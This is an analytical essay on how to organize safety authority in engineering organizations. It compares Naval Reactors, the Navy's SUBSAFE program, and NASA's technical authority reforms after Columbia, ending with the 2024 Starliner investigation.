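At Naval Reactors, the engineers themselves hold strong technical authority, no safety department has power over them, and the law protects their director from the rest of the Navy. This supports leaving safety with the people who do the work if they belong to a similar organization. It offers much less support for leaving safety with a program manager whose superiors can replace him for missing a launch date.

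### Would the arrangement work elsewhere?

The Navy's impressive record of 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident does not show which part of its system prevented accidents. Naval reactors have large safety margins and respond slowly when something fails, so operators usually have time to act. Failures on the shuttle could become catastrophic much faster. The Navy also drew on decades of experience with earlier reactors when it built new ones, used a small group of long-standing suppliers, and chose its staff with unusual care. The director interviewed every candidate for an engineering job at headquarters. By 1979, about a quarter of the engineers there had been in the program for more than 20 years.

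Rickover did not think the parts of his system would work separately. He told Congress about another admiral whose ships had serious engineering problems and who had asked him for a copy of one procedure for identifying faulty equipment. The procedure did not help. Rickover said the admiral had wanted a checklist that would "magically" solve a problem he did not understand. He warned the committee against keeping the parts of the system they liked and discarding those that seemed too hard.

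The Naval Reactors system includes outside checking, which critics of safety departments might like to discard. Each laboratory has its own safety committees, which report to the general manager separately from the people whose work they review. They can comment on a proposal but not approve or reject it. About 70 people from Naval Reactors work in each laboratory's field office, where they inspect and audit. The two laboratories together employ about 5,500 people, so there is roughly one government overseer for every 40 employees. At shipyards and training reactors, Naval Reactors representatives can stop an unsafe operation. Kauffman said that if a representative has a training reactor shut down, the reactor can't restart without the admiral's agreement.

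An examining board also tests every nuclear ship's crew each year and reports to both the ship's superiors and Naval Reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, reviews the safety of new designs. Naval Reactors therefore doesn't show that good engineers can do without outside checks.

Even NASA's team did not recommend copying the arrangement. It suggested that NASA strengthen both its engineering organizations and its independent safety analysis, and consider giving independent safety staff a larger role in decisions. The team's leader came from NASA's safety office, which stood to gain from this advice, but there was also a good reason for it. Naval Reactors could manage with a small safety section because the rest of its engineers had learned to do much of what a safety department does. They had spent six months at a reactor engineering school, and they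 kept studying accidents afterward, including NASA's. Since 1996, more than 5,000 people in the program had attended a seminar on the loss of Challenger. Fifteen senior NASA managers attended the 143rd session in May 2003, three months after the loss of Columbia.

Bowman cautioned that an organization cannot create this kind of culture quickly or by directive. If NASA had abolished its safety office in the hope that its engineers would take over, it might have spent years without a safety office or engineers ready to do its work.

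### Paperwork and useful delay

According to the argument about friction, a safety department relies on documents because its staff do not design or operate the equipment and have to learn about it from others. Documents are the easiest thing to ask for, and the department can count them, file them and show them to an investigator. Engineers soon learn what the department will accept, which may differ from what they would write if they were trying to find a fault. Each accident adds another form, and nobody wants to be the person who removed one before the next accident.

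The shuttle program had some of these symptoms, such as waivers that went ten years without a review. The paperwork may have remained in place long after everyone had stopped thinking about the hazards. But the program's own managers ran the waiver process, so an overly powerful safety department cannot have created the paperwork.

Naval Reactors offers an even stronger reason to doubt that the safety department is the cause of the paperwork. It has no powerful safety department, yet it produces an enormous amount of paper. Engineers cannot take official action by email and must put technical recommendations and replies in formal letters. Field offices, contractors and the captains of nuclear ships send the admiral regular written reports. In the early 1990s, a 14-month General Accounting Office review found that field offices had carried out 919 formal audits at the laboratories over three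 years, about six a week. One laboratory had generated 199 reports of radiological deficiencies in a single month.

Almost all of the problems in these documents were minor. The General Accounting Office thought this showed that the audits were thorough, and it told Congress that it had found no significant deficiencies. A critic could argue that the same 919 audits wasted engineers' time. The counts are not enough to settle the disagreement, because they do not show how many hours the audits took or how many faults half as many audits would have missed.

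Unlike a form that goes into a safety department's files, the cognizant engineer's letter at Naval Reactors is the decision itself, and its recipients have to agree or object. Engineers also write "Why?" documents to explain the reason for a technical choice to whoever inherits the design. The people who own a requirement join the audits of it to see whether it makes sense in a shipyard. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the yard had followed a useless requirement, but its owners could go back to headquarters and change it.

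Defenders of separate safety authority have a good reply to complaints about delay, which is that a check that never delays anything probably isn't checking much. Rickover said that he had several times stopped work to redesign or rebuild equipment, despite the cost and the lost time. A three-week wait for a waiver is useful if an engineer is running a new test on the valve, but not if the request is sitting on a desk.

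An official of the nuclear safety board asked Kauffman why sending everything through headquarters did not create a huge bottleneck. He answered that his staff dealt with urgent problems first and could impose a temporary restriction while they worked on a permanent answer. Earlier that year, they had found a possible fault in a circuit. They evaluated it for about 36 hours, then restricted how the crews could operate the plant so that the ships did not have to wait for a permanent answer. They later developed a repair that made the restriction unnecessary. A program can use this method whenever a safe temporary measure exists, but it will not help with a rocket launch, because a rocket has no restricted mode between staying on the ground and flying.

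A step that rarely changes a decision can still be worth keeping if it prevents rare disasters. Suppose a review takes 1,000 hours of engineers' time a year, at $100 an hour, and catches one fault every ten years that would have destroyed a $50 million rocket. The review costs $100,000 a year and saves an average of $5 million a year. But because it changes nothing in nine years out of ten, a manager looking for savings would probably cancel it.

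A better test is to give the reviewers faults to find. An organization could slip 20 known mistakes into documents going to a safety office, track them so that none reaches the hardware, and count how many the office catches. If the reviewers catch 15, the delay may well be worth it, even if they have not found a serious fault in years. If they catch none, the review is a waste of time no matter how dangerous the hazard. The same test works on line engineers who review each other's designs, so it does not favor either side.

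Catching a mistake is useful only if somebody acts on it. Naval Reactors allows an alarm only if an operator has to respond to it. At Three Mile Island, according to NASA, more than 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and another 100 went off as it began. A manager could apply the Naval Reactors rule to safety paperwork by asking who has to act when a form arrives. If nobody does, the engineer who fills it in could spend that time checking welds.

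## The case for independent authority held by working engineers

Few program managers have the legal protection that let Naval Reactors keep technical authority inside the program. The third position would move that authority outside the program, as the Columbia board wanted, but give it to engineers who still design, test and analyze hardware. These engineers could refuse a program manager without risking their jobs, and they would know the hardware well enough to have good reasons for refusing.

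### Cold water and an empty gun

To help Congress check on NASA's reforms after the Columbia accident, its staff asked for comments from David Woods, a professor of ergonomics at Ohio State University who had advised the accident board. They then asked him how to design a safety organization. He wrote in *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) that the question caught him "completely off guard". He also testified at a hearing on October 29, 2003, published in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The Future of NASA* (2016).

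Woods says a safety organization's job is hard because it is supposed to question what managers believe about their own risks, and its questions stop work. He calls this the "cold water". When the managers ask what they should do instead, given their budget and launch date, the safety organization has little to suggest, a problem Woods calls the "empty gun". After a while, managers stop listening. An accident makes the safety organization bolder only until memories fade, a pattern that Gehman also saw at NASA. Woods adds that safety spending matters most when an organization can least afford it, since a program that is behind schedule is most likely to use up its margin.

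He concluded that a successful safety organization has to be four things:

- independent, with its own funding, leaders who answer to someone outside the normal chain of command, and a voice that challenges senior managers' assumptions;
- involved in everyday decisions, for example by owning technical standards, granting waivers, reviewing readiness and defining anomalies;
- informed, because it finds out for itself how people actually do the work;
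- informative, because it uses what it learns to change managers' view of the risks and to direct money to the weak points.

Woods wrote that these requirements conflict. A safety office with a say among senior managers can lose touch with operations, and managers who find it threatening can keep it "busy tabulating irrelevant counts". An engineer who works in the program every day hears much more, but she may come to share its assumptions. Senior managers also don't welcome news that challenges them, so Woods expected them to try to dominate the safety organization from time to time, and he noted that he was asking them to fund a group whose job was to question them.

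His solution is to give the safety organization control of enough money to help the line managers it criticizes. For instance, if it finds that they respond badly to anomalies, it could develop and pay for new training.

Woods also compares safety to a fishery, which fishermen can ruin even though each is only trying to make a living. The usual remedy is a central authority that orders everyone to fish less. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources, found that such orders work poorly and that several overlapping authorities can do better. Woods takes this as support for more than one center of power over safety. The comparison helps only up to a point, because fishermen can see their catch shrinking, while the shuttle's managers saw one successful landing after another.

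Woods analyzes the problem but provides no data comparing organizations that meet his four requirements with those that do not. After any accident, people could also use a failure to meet those requirements as an excuse, just as they can use a lack of independence.

### Three rulings on one valve

Suppose the drawing for the thin valve specifies a 3.0-millimeter wall, and the engineer measures 2.8. The program manager requests a waiver.

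The request might go to an independent office at headquarters that has no involvement in the work. Its reviewers have their own budget and don't fear the program manager, but they have never seen the valve and don't know why somebody chose 3.0. They can sign because the form is complete, or refuse because 2.8 is less than 3.0. If they refuse, the program manager will ask what thickness they would accept, and they won't be able to tell him. He will then complain to his superiors, with some justification.

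A safety engineer on the program's payroll would be involved but dependent. She knows that the 3.0 includes a generous allowance for corrosion. She also knows that two more valves from the same batch came out thin, which isn't on the form, so the supplier's tools may be worn. But the program manager writes her appraisal. She approves the valve, which may well be fine, and leaves the question about the supplier until after the launch.

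In another version of this case, the request goes to an engineer in a separate department who owns the wall-thickness requirement for every rocket the agency flies. She has run burst tests on valves like this one, and she asks about the rest of the batch. She uses her own budget to have two of the other thin valves pressurized until they break, which takes three days. If both hold well beyond flight pressure, she grants a waiver for this launch and sends someone to the supplier. If one breaks early, the launch is delayed, but the program manager knows why and what would fix the problem.

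The third engineer in this story is an ideal case because she has time, money and exactly the right experience. The story doesn't show whether an organization can find enough people like her.

### SUBSAFE and the loss of Thresher

The US Navy has tried something close to the third arrangement in its Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). The program began after the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. The Navy does not know the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thinks at least one joint in the seawater piping failed and flooded the engine room. On this account, spray shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air lines that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

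Thresher went to sea even though the shipyard had evidence that many of the submarine's silver-brazed joints were substandard. About 3,000 of these joints were exposed to full sea pressure. During the last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all.

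The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss. The program covers only keeping the sea out and getting a flooding submarine back to the surface. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011), an MIT engineer who studies accidents, thinks this narrow focus makes the extra work easier for people to accept. She puts the number of people involved at 40,000, many of them contractors.

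The Navy divides authority among three parties, an arrangement it calls a "three-legged stool". A program manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and quality. The technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow any departure from them. A safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and checks that the other two comply.

The program manager can choose only among designs that the technical authority has found acceptable. This does much to solve the problem of the empty gun, because he learns what he may do as well as what he may not. In the Department of Energy's summary of the October 2003 meeting between the nuclear safety board and members of the Columbia board, one participant describes NASA's proposed authority differently, as having "veto power, not directive power".

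Technical authority in the Navy belongs to named specialists. Each holds a warrant, a formal grant of authority over one technical area, and answers for the decisions made there. However, the independence of the program manager, the technical authority and the safety office has limits. In 2003 the safety office and the technical authority's representative both belonged to the Navy's Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head certified submarines after major overhauls, so they could defy a program manager more easily than their own director.

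### Certification, audits and a recording

Suppose a shipyard has to replace a seawater pipe on a certified submarine. Before anyone cuts the old pipe, the yard opens a record that lists the work and the standards it must meet. The new pipe comes from stock the yard has tracked since purchase. A welder qualified in that procedure makes the joint, and inspectors test it. The people who authorize, perform and certify the work all sign their names.

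The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine and calls them "objective quality evidence". Without them it will not certify the work, Sullivan said, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". According to Leveson, estimates of the probability of failure do not count because they are usually impossible to verify.

After a major overhaul, the program manager collects the evidence, and the technical authority and the safety office review it. The manager then presents it to a senior official with representatives of both offices present. Any participant can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem. If the official approves, the submarine goes out for sea trials, and the Navy reviews it again before allowing unrestricted operations. Periodic inspections of critical parts continue throughout the submarine's service.

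All this produces a lot of paperwork, but each signature links a person to a specific joint, which could strengthen that person's sense of owning it. Signing could also become a habit, and the Navy relies on audits to check whether the work was done.

According to Leveson, a typical audit team has 20 to 30 members. About 80 percent come from other SUBSAFE sites and the rest from headquarters, so most of the auditors do similar work and can take any better method they see back to their own sites. They can record a deficiency only if someone has clearly violated a requirement, and they record anything else as an "operational improvement". The yards must also audit themselves, and every two years people from the field examine headquarters.

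Everyone at headquarters who does SUBSAFE work, from apprentices to admirals, attends annual training. They watch a film about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. Many designers and senior managers have another reason to care about safety, because they routinely ride the submarines on sea trials.

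Admiral Walt Cantrell told Leveson that skeptical NASA visitors picked a sailor at random and asked him about SUBSAFE. The sailor, a second-class machinist's mate, described the program correctly and explained why it mattered. This is one admiral's story about one sailor, and knowing the rules is different from following them, but it suggests that a strong outside authority had not led this man to see safety as someone else's responsibility.

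### What the record can show

Sullivan counted sixteen American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years, while Leveson counted fifteen. When Leveson published her book in 2011, the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

One loss every three years is too high a baseline. Twelve of the fifteen losses on Leveson's list happened by 1944, and the other three happened over the next 19 years, about one every six years. At that rate the Navy would have expected to lose about seven more submarines by 2010. If losses came at random, the chance of losing none would be less than one in a thousand, so something had clearly improved.

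It is hard to tell which of the Navy's changes after Thresher account for its later submarine safety record. The Navy changed its hardware as well as its organization, adding a better system for emptying the ballast tanks in an emergency and controls that let the crew shut seawater valves from a central panel. These might have saved lives however the Navy organized safety authority. The separate safety office dates only from September 1985, by which time the Navy had gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine, so the record provides little evidence of how much that office contributed.

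The Navy lost the submarine Scorpion in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, but Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified. To get it back to sea sooner, the Chief of Naval Operations had allowed a shortened overhaul in 1967 and postponed the SUBSAFE inspections. The Navy also had not made the design changes to Scorpion that followed the loss of Thresher. Leveson reports that one of Scorpion's own torpedoes most likely exploded inside the hull. Sullivan told Congress that, on the evidence, SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

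If they are right, the perfect record depends partly on how the Navy counts losses. If the Navy had finished the work on time, Scorpion would have been certified, the torpedo would presumably have exploded anyway, and the Navy would now count one certified submarine lost. It would be unfair to blame SUBSAFE for a torpedo, but some of the losses before 1963 may also have had causes that SUBSAFE does not cover, and the program should not be credited with preventing more of those. Scorpion is also a warning about authority, because four years after Thresher the Navy's most senior officer could still set SUBSAFE's requirements aside when he needed submarines.

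Two later events are better evidence than the count of losses. The Navy ordered a review of the whole program in 1984 and set up the separate safety office the following year. The office's audits and a group of senior reviewers found that people had grown complacent and begun to treat standards as goals. SUBSAFE had drifted much as the shuttle program did, but the Navy noticed before it lost a crew, partly because it had given independent people the job of looking. In January 2005, the submarine San Francisco ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One sailor died and the bow was badly damaged, but the parts that SUBSAFE covers survived. The pressure hull held, the emergency system for emptying the tanks worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

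NASA was already studying SUBSAFE when it lost Columbia. In a report dated December 20, 2002, less than four weeks before the launch, NASA (2002) listed the Navy's model for checking compliance among the ideas it might adopt. Forty Navy staff were visiting Kennedy Space Center the week Columbia launched from there. The report also listed differences between the two programs, including how far they rely on older designs and their chances of recovering from a critical failure. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that in peacetime the Navy can keep a submarine in port until it meets its safety goals, while NASA often faces pressures that make waiting harder. So a safety authority's decision to delay will seem more reasonable in the peacetime Navy than at NASA when it is under such pressure.

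### Where Leveson would put the safety engineers

SUBSAFE mostly checks whether submarines are built and maintained to the standards. Leveson is more concerned with system safety engineering, which means finding the hazards in a whole system and designing them out. She wants safety engineers to work close to the designers because, by one estimate she cites, 70 to 80 percent of the decisions most critical to safety come during early concept development.

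Leveson describes what happens when safety engineers work separately from the designers. The safety engineers analyze hazards while the designers settle the main features of the system, and the analysis arrives as a critique of a finished design. By then a major change would cost too much, so the designers defend what they have, and the review becomes an argument about whether the hazard is real. If the designers lose, they patch the design. Leveson thinks this happens because the designers get the information too late to use it, not because they care too little about safety.

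In the valve example, an engineer who joins the project in its first month might suggest a layout in which a burst valve would vent harmlessly overboard, but a week before launch she can only decide whether to accept the 0.2 millimeters.

Some safety engineers who are cut off from design produce what Leveson calls "cosmetic system safety", in which they keep careful hazard logs that support decisions the project has already made. She considers a quality assurance department "the worst place" for safety, because people then expect safety work to be auditing after the fact, and because such departments often lack the prestige to influence decisions.

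In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld reduce Leveson's position to three principles. System safety needs a direct link to decision-makers and influence over them, direct communication with most of the organization, and independence from project management, "but not engineering". NASA had roughly the reverse. Its safety staff depended on projects for funding and worked in quality assurance offices, away from the mainstream engineers.

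Leveson's principles would partly answer the complaint that a safety department takes responsibility for hazards away from the people who understand them. But safety staff would still find it difficult to avoid both "getting into bed" with a project and standing so far back that they lose sight of it. Leveson warns against both, and recommends working groups as a solution. On Aegis, a shipboard combat system, the Navy's principal for safety chaired a group that included the main contractor's safety lead. Its members coordinated the safety work in their own organizations and also reported to a separate Navy board that reviews weapon safety.

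### Scarce engineers and a captured panel

This arrangement needs senior engineers who are good enough to design the system but spend much of their time ruling on other people's designs. Even the Navy has trouble finding them. Sullivan told Congress that his command, faced with downsizing and an aging workforce, had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300. He still worried about its ability to support the submarine programs properly.

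A smaller organization may have only five people who understand its valves well, and all five may be designing them. It can take one of them off design work to hold the safety authority, which might make the valves worse, or give the authority to someone who knows less, which recreates the problem of an uninvolved headquarters office. If it has similar projects, it could also borrow reviewers from them, as SUBSAFE does for its audits.

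Involvement can also weaken independence. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe a shuttle safety review panel that NASA set up in 1981 to examine new hazards and the reasons for declaring old ones closed. At first its chair and members came from the safety organizations. The shuttle program then asked to have a few people advise the panel. Some years later the program's representatives became members, and eventually they led it. By 2000 they outnumbered the safety engineers, and the program office ran the panel and supplied its chair, in violation of a NASA-wide rule. Someone proposed taking away the safety engineers' votes but gave up after an uproar. By then the panel could review only problems that the program had not seen before, which excluded foam.

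The first of those steps would have looked like an improvement because it brought in people who knew the shuttle well and, by Woods's criteria, made the panel more involved and better informed. Woods foresaw attempts by management to take over and would guard against them with separate funding and leaders from outside the chain of command. But the panel started out under the safety organization, with a rule to protect its chair, and it still needed somebody with the power and nerve to object when the program asked for its first seat.

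Giving authority to good engineers also doesn't settle whether other engineers will become less careful about safety. In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) note that when two parties control the same process, each may think the other is taking the necessary action. A technical authority could easily assume that the shipyard had checked all 3,000 joints, while the shipyard assumed that anyone worried about them would have asked it to test more than 145.

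## What NASA did after Columbia

NASA set out to follow the Columbia board's Recommendation 7.5-1, and by 2005 it had a new technical authority with its own chain of command and its own funding. Within about a year, NASA began replacing it with a different arrangement, which still exists. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the recommendation, but it was a poor test because NASA replaced the original arrangement before anyone could measure its effect.

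### Warrant holders

NASA called its first attempt the Independent Technical Authority. It was more a set of powers held by particular people than an organization. The Administrator gave authority over technical requirements to NASA's Chief Engineer, who delegated parts of it to experts called warrant holders, much as the Navy does with submarines. Each warrant belonged to the person rather than the post, and covered either one system, such as the shuttle's orbiter, or one engineering discipline across the whole agency.

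Warrant holders set the standards in their areas, ruled on waivers, and made sure someone analyzed the hazards and designers used the results. They could not report to a program manager or take funding from a program. They and the engineers who helped them charged their hours on warrant work to a pool of funds at headquarters. Warrant holders also relied on "trusted agents" across the agency to collect and analyze data.

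If the engineer had found the thin valve in 2005, a warrant holder would have ruled on the waiver, perhaps after asking a trusted agent on the project for test results. But warrant holders had the same authority as a program manager only on human safety. If a burst valve could destroy a satellite but hurt nobody, the program manager could still weigh the risk against cost and schedule. If it could hurt someone and the warrant holder and program manager disagreed, either could take the dispute to headquarters.

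NASA also kept its safety offices. It described the new authority as a first look at human safety, from inside engineering, and the safety offices as a second, independent look at whether the program had complied. This partly answered the complaint that safety ends up with auditors, since engineers would judge the valve first. But it also put two sets of checkers behind the engineer who measured the valve, and any of the three might rely on the others.

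In practice, the separation was not always as clear as NASA's policy required. *SOFIA's Engineer Contradicts Claims by Griffin and Cleave* (Cowing, 2006) reproduces the opening of a memo from the chief engineer of SOFIA, a telescope that NASA was mounting in a jumbo jet. The memo disputed what the head of the agency had claimed about the project, and a congressman brought it up at a hearing, so the chief engineer was evidently willing to contradict senior management. But the chief engineer also mentioned being SOFIA's warrant holder, and a program's own chief engineer is an odd choice for an outside check on that program.

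### Two hundred simulated runs

In 2005 NASA's Chief Engineer asked Nancy Leveson's group at MIT to work out how the new authority could fail. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) started from a single hazard, that poor decisions by engineers and managers would lead to an accident. They listed what NASA would have to do to prevent it, such as leaving safety-related technical decisions to highly qualified experts. Then they drew a model of everyone involved and matched each requirement to the people responsible for it. They found that nobody was responsible for some duties and that others overlapped.

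Next, they considered four ways the authority could go wrong. It could approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, take too long, or decide correctly and have no effect. They applied these to each job in the model. The group's later *ESMD Final Report* (2007) gives the example of the Chief Engineer's duty to maintain standards. He might never write them, write inadequate ones, let outside pressure weaken them, or fail to update them as conditions changed. The group identified 250 risks this way and thought most of them important.

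The group used system dynamics, which simulates how quantities affect each other over time, to find out which risks mattered most. In their model of the shuttle program, successful launches raise managers' expectations, which increases the pressure to launch. Success also makes people complacent, so the program puts less into safety. Accidents usually come years later, and until then the cuts look harmless. The model had nine linked parts, including the launch rate, the age of the shuttles, the safety staff and the authority.

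Dulac and colleagues ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the numbers that described the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority quickly gained influence, then slowly lost some of it as people came to see safety as a solved problem, but kept risk low for a long time. In the others, its influence rose and then collapsed. This happened when the authority had too few staff, too little money or support, or no power over operational decisions. Past a certain point, the decline reinforced itself. Accidents in these runs brought in more money for safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost their credibility, and they issued many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

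The 75 percent figure depends on the ranges the group chose, so it is not the probability that NASA's reform would work. The group built its model from accident reports, interviews, NASA's own plan and Leveson's long experience with the agency. An earlier version simply assumed that the authority would bring better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety staff, so it was almost certain to show lower risk. The simulations also covered 1,000 months, or about 83 years, while NASA was already dropping the real warrant system after one or two years. The NASA office in charge of the authority helped pay for the research.

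The weak points the group found in the design are more useful, because they don't depend much on the numbers. Warrant holders were protected from a program's budget and schedule pressures, but trusted agents were not. Agents still had project work to do, so one who had to tell a warrant holder about a problem with a valve might be on the team that needed the valve installed by Friday. The authority also depended on safety analyses by people outside it. If too many problems arrived at once, overworked agents might cut corners, and the badly solved problems would add to the backlog.

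In the simulations, waivers piled up only once risk was already rising fast, while the number of problems under investigation rose earlier. If that is right, the Columbia board's count of waivers was a late warning. The group also suggested tracking whether the best engineers still wanted to be warrant holders. In later simulations for the NASA office developing new spacecraft, it found that assigning respected leaders to safety engineering made the finished system much safer and added little expense or delay.

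Dulac and colleagues reported no result on engineers' sense of responsibility. Their model included how alert employees were to safety problems and how much they feared reporting them, but the published runs do not compare how hard engineers looked for hazards with and without warrant holders. In the model, complacency comes from a string of successful launches and would set in whether or not anyone else was checking.

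### Fourteen new launch dates

While the MIT group ran its simulations, NASA was preparing the shuttle to fly again, and an outside task group was checking its progress on the board's recommendations. Seven members of the task group added their own observations. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, listed the launch dates NASA had set for the next flight, which it moved 14 times after the accident. The launch was never officially more than a year away, though the shuttle stayed on the ground for almost two and a half years. Engineers said repeatedly that they would have chosen different repairs if they had known how long they had. For instance, NASA settled for a simple "drip lip" instead of a heater on one part of the fuel tank, and later had to roll the shuttle back from the launch pad to install the heater.

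The program did not always listen to NASA's new independent bodies. NASA had created an Engineering and Safety Center, which could quickly bring in technical experts from across the agency. Ralph Roe of that center formally asked for a pause so that it could evaluate the program's new computer models, some of which predicted damage from debris. According to Crippen and colleagues, the program ignored the request, although the center later reviewed some of the models.

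They also described a way to avoid requesting waivers. Critics had so often attacked the shuttle program for having too many waivers that it had become reluctant to request more. The fuel tank project therefore recorded the gaps in its certification in a "Verification Limitations Document", reasoning that it would then need no waivers. If a program can avoid requesting waivers, the sole power to grant them provides much less control.

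The seven finished writing before the first flight in July 2005, when the warrant holders were still new, so they were describing NASA's climate as the authority began, not the authority's results. They acknowledged real improvements and thought much of the workforce understood what had to change. They mostly criticized leaders. NASA had encouraged everyone to speak up, and more people did, "but not many more were listening".

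### Why NASA dropped the warrants

Michael Griffin, an engineer, became NASA's Administrator in April 2005. After the shuttle's first return flight that summer, he and the Chief Engineer began to phase out the warrant holders. Technical authority would instead run through the ordinary management of NASA's field centers, down through their engineering departments to a chief engineer on each project. The department responsible for a discipline would own its requirements, instead of a single person. NASA also planned to appoint Technical Fellows, senior experts with executive pay who would lead their disciplines but hold no technical authority.

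NASA gave the centers' safety offices their own technical authority over requirements in areas such as system safety and reliability. It made health and medical the third branch of technical authority. Under the later rules, all three branches apply to every space flight program, crewed or uncrewed.

NASA wanted to strengthen technical expertise throughout the agency and make clear who was responsible for what. Griffin addressed the second goal in two emails to NASA executives in the spring of 2006. In April he explained that an authority outside the program sets the technical requirements for safe operation, the program manager meets them, and the safety staff check that the manager has met them. Before a flight, each certifies their own part. For the thin valve, the technical authority would certify that the rule on wall thickness was good enough, the program manager that the valve complied,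 and the safety office that the program manager was right.

In May, some officials at the centers still believed that they owned all the requirements, including what a mission was supposed to achieve. Griffin told them that they did not. He said they could argue with program managers about performance, but the managers and their superiors would make the final decision unless the Administrator's office overruled them, which would be "a big deal".

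Confusion over accountability was therefore a stated concern when NASA made the change. But Griffin was complaining about officials who claimed too much authority, not about engineers who did too little because somebody else was looking after safety. These emails alone don't justify citing the end of the warrant system as evidence of dilution.

Giving requirements to departments was also a strange way to make responsibility clearer. Rickover disliked shared responsibility and would surely have preferred a warrant issued to a named person. The later rules partly returned to naming individuals. According to NASA, technical authority passes down from the Administrator to specific people, who are funded from outside the program and appraised by the center's engineering managers. They have to present the view of the center's engineers as well as their own. The engineers who do a program's detailed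 work cannot hold the authority, because the program pays them. NASA thus ended up with something close to the third position, except that the people who rule on waivers are not working engineers but have to consult them.

The rules also limit which requirements the technical authority controls. Suppose NASA's standards require a tank to survive 1.5 times its working pressure, and a project aims for 2 because it doesn't quite trust a new material. The project can later go back to 1.5 on its own, and needs the technical authority's approval only to go below 1.5. Similarly, if the program itself chose the thin valve's 3.0-millimeter wall and the agency's minimum was 2.5, the program could accept 2.8 without asking anyone outside. The Columbia board had wanted the outside authority to control much more.

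### Griffin's two chains of command

In *The Role of Governance*, Griffin argued for keeping the program and technical chains of command separate. He reasoned that people who run programs want to finish on time and within budget, while technical people want to do things perfectly, whatever the cost. Without this separation, he argued, one side will dominate, "always to the detriment of either the project or the institution". He wanted the two chains to meet only at the top of the agency, with either side free to appeal.

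The Columbia board had mainly feared that program managers would overrule engineers. Griffin thought that engineers with unchecked authority would do harm too. For example, they can spend years improving a design without finishing it.

His example was the second flight after Columbia, in July 2006. The program decided to launch, but officials outside it appealed because they worried that foam would come off the ice-frost ramps, pieces of insulation that cover brackets on the fuel tank. Nobody at a lower level could settle the dispute, so it went to Griffin. He approved the launch, and the crew came home safely.

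Griffin thought the process had worked well, and in one important respect he was right. Rodney Rocha never sent his email about the foam during Columbia's last flight, but three years later an objection about foam reached the head of the agency before launch. Griffin was not a neutral judge, though, because NASA had committed itself to meeting its obligations to the space station and retiring the shuttle by 2010, and a long delay would have endangered both. The safe landing is also weak evidence that he made the right decision, since the shuttle had landed safely many times before Columbia was lost.

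### What 22 flights can show

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia before NASA retired it in 2011, and no more crews died. Two of the previous 113 flights had ended in the loss of the shuttle. At that rate, the chance of 22 flights in a row without a loss is about two in three, so the record would be unsurprising even if NASA had changed nothing. The chance would fall to one in 20 only after about 168 flights without a loss, which is more than the 135 flights the shuttle made in total.

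NASA changed much more than technical authority. It modified the fuel tank to shed less foam and gave crews a sensor to inspect the heat shield in orbit, which could have found the hole in Columbia's wing. Either change might have saved a crew no matter how NASA was organized. The MIT group warned in *ESMD Final Report* that NASA was changing so quickly that the group's models of technical authority, based on a March 2005 plan, already needed updating.

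Comparing the warrant system with its successor is no easier, because NASA began replacing the warrant holders after a single shuttle flight. Counting the hazards that program engineers found themselves on the same hardware, before and after each change, would have been a better way to test whether either arrangement weakened their ownership of safety. That would be difficult now because NASA has gone from operating an old shuttle to buying flights on new capsules, and many of the engineers who build those capsules don't work for NASA.

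### Starliner

Boeing owns one of those capsules, Starliner, and NASA's Commercial Crew Program manages the contract. In June 2024 Starliner carried its first crew to the space station for a planned eight-day trip. Thrusters failed on the way, and NASA and Boeing spent the summer trying to find out why. NASA brought Starliner home empty that September, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, Aerospace America reported. NASA (2026) put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, although nobody was hurt.

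In February 2026, NASA released its investigation of the Starliner failure. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reprints a long passage about how the agency decided whether to bring the crew home in the damaged capsule. Leaders at Boeing and in the Commercial Crew Program seemed ready to use the capsule while others still had technical doubts. NASA's technical authorities "felt their input was undervalued or ignored". One person described opposing the program as "pushing a rock uphill". Getting more analysis before the final decision required intervention through the agency's governance process.

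It is discouraging that people with formal technical authority felt this way 18 years after Griffin's emails. Still, the program could not settle the matter by itself, and the astronauts did not ride home in Starliner. The Space Review reported that shortly before the decision, NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, said he had been concentrating on "combating organizational silence", even if that slowed things down. The separate chain of command seems to have helped more by providing a way around the program's managers than by influencing them.

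An interviewee in the investigation recalled colleagues saying of one leader, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." People who stop raising concerns have given up some of their ownership of safety, but these people stopped because they thought someone had already made the decision, not because they had left the problem to a safety office. Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, offered one explanation for the leaders' attitude. According to The Space Review, he said that witnesses routinely believed the program's managers "could only succeed if Starliner launched".

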